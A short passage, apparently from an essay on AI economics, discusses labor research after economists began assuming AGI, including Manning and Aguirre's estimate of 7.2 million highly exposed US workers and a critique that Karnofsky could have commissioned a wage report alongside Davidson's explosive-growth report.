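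Once economists accepted the assumption, work on labor followed quickly. Restrepo's paper on wages after AGI came from this conference. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated that 7.2 million American workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that Open Philanthropy has funded, so labor economics was also growing within the field of AI risk.

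A shortage of models is a reasonable excuse for not citing any in 2021, but a weaker excuse for not asking for them. Karnofsky prompted Davidson to write the first thorough report on whether AI could drive explosive growth, and could also have asked for a companion report on wages.
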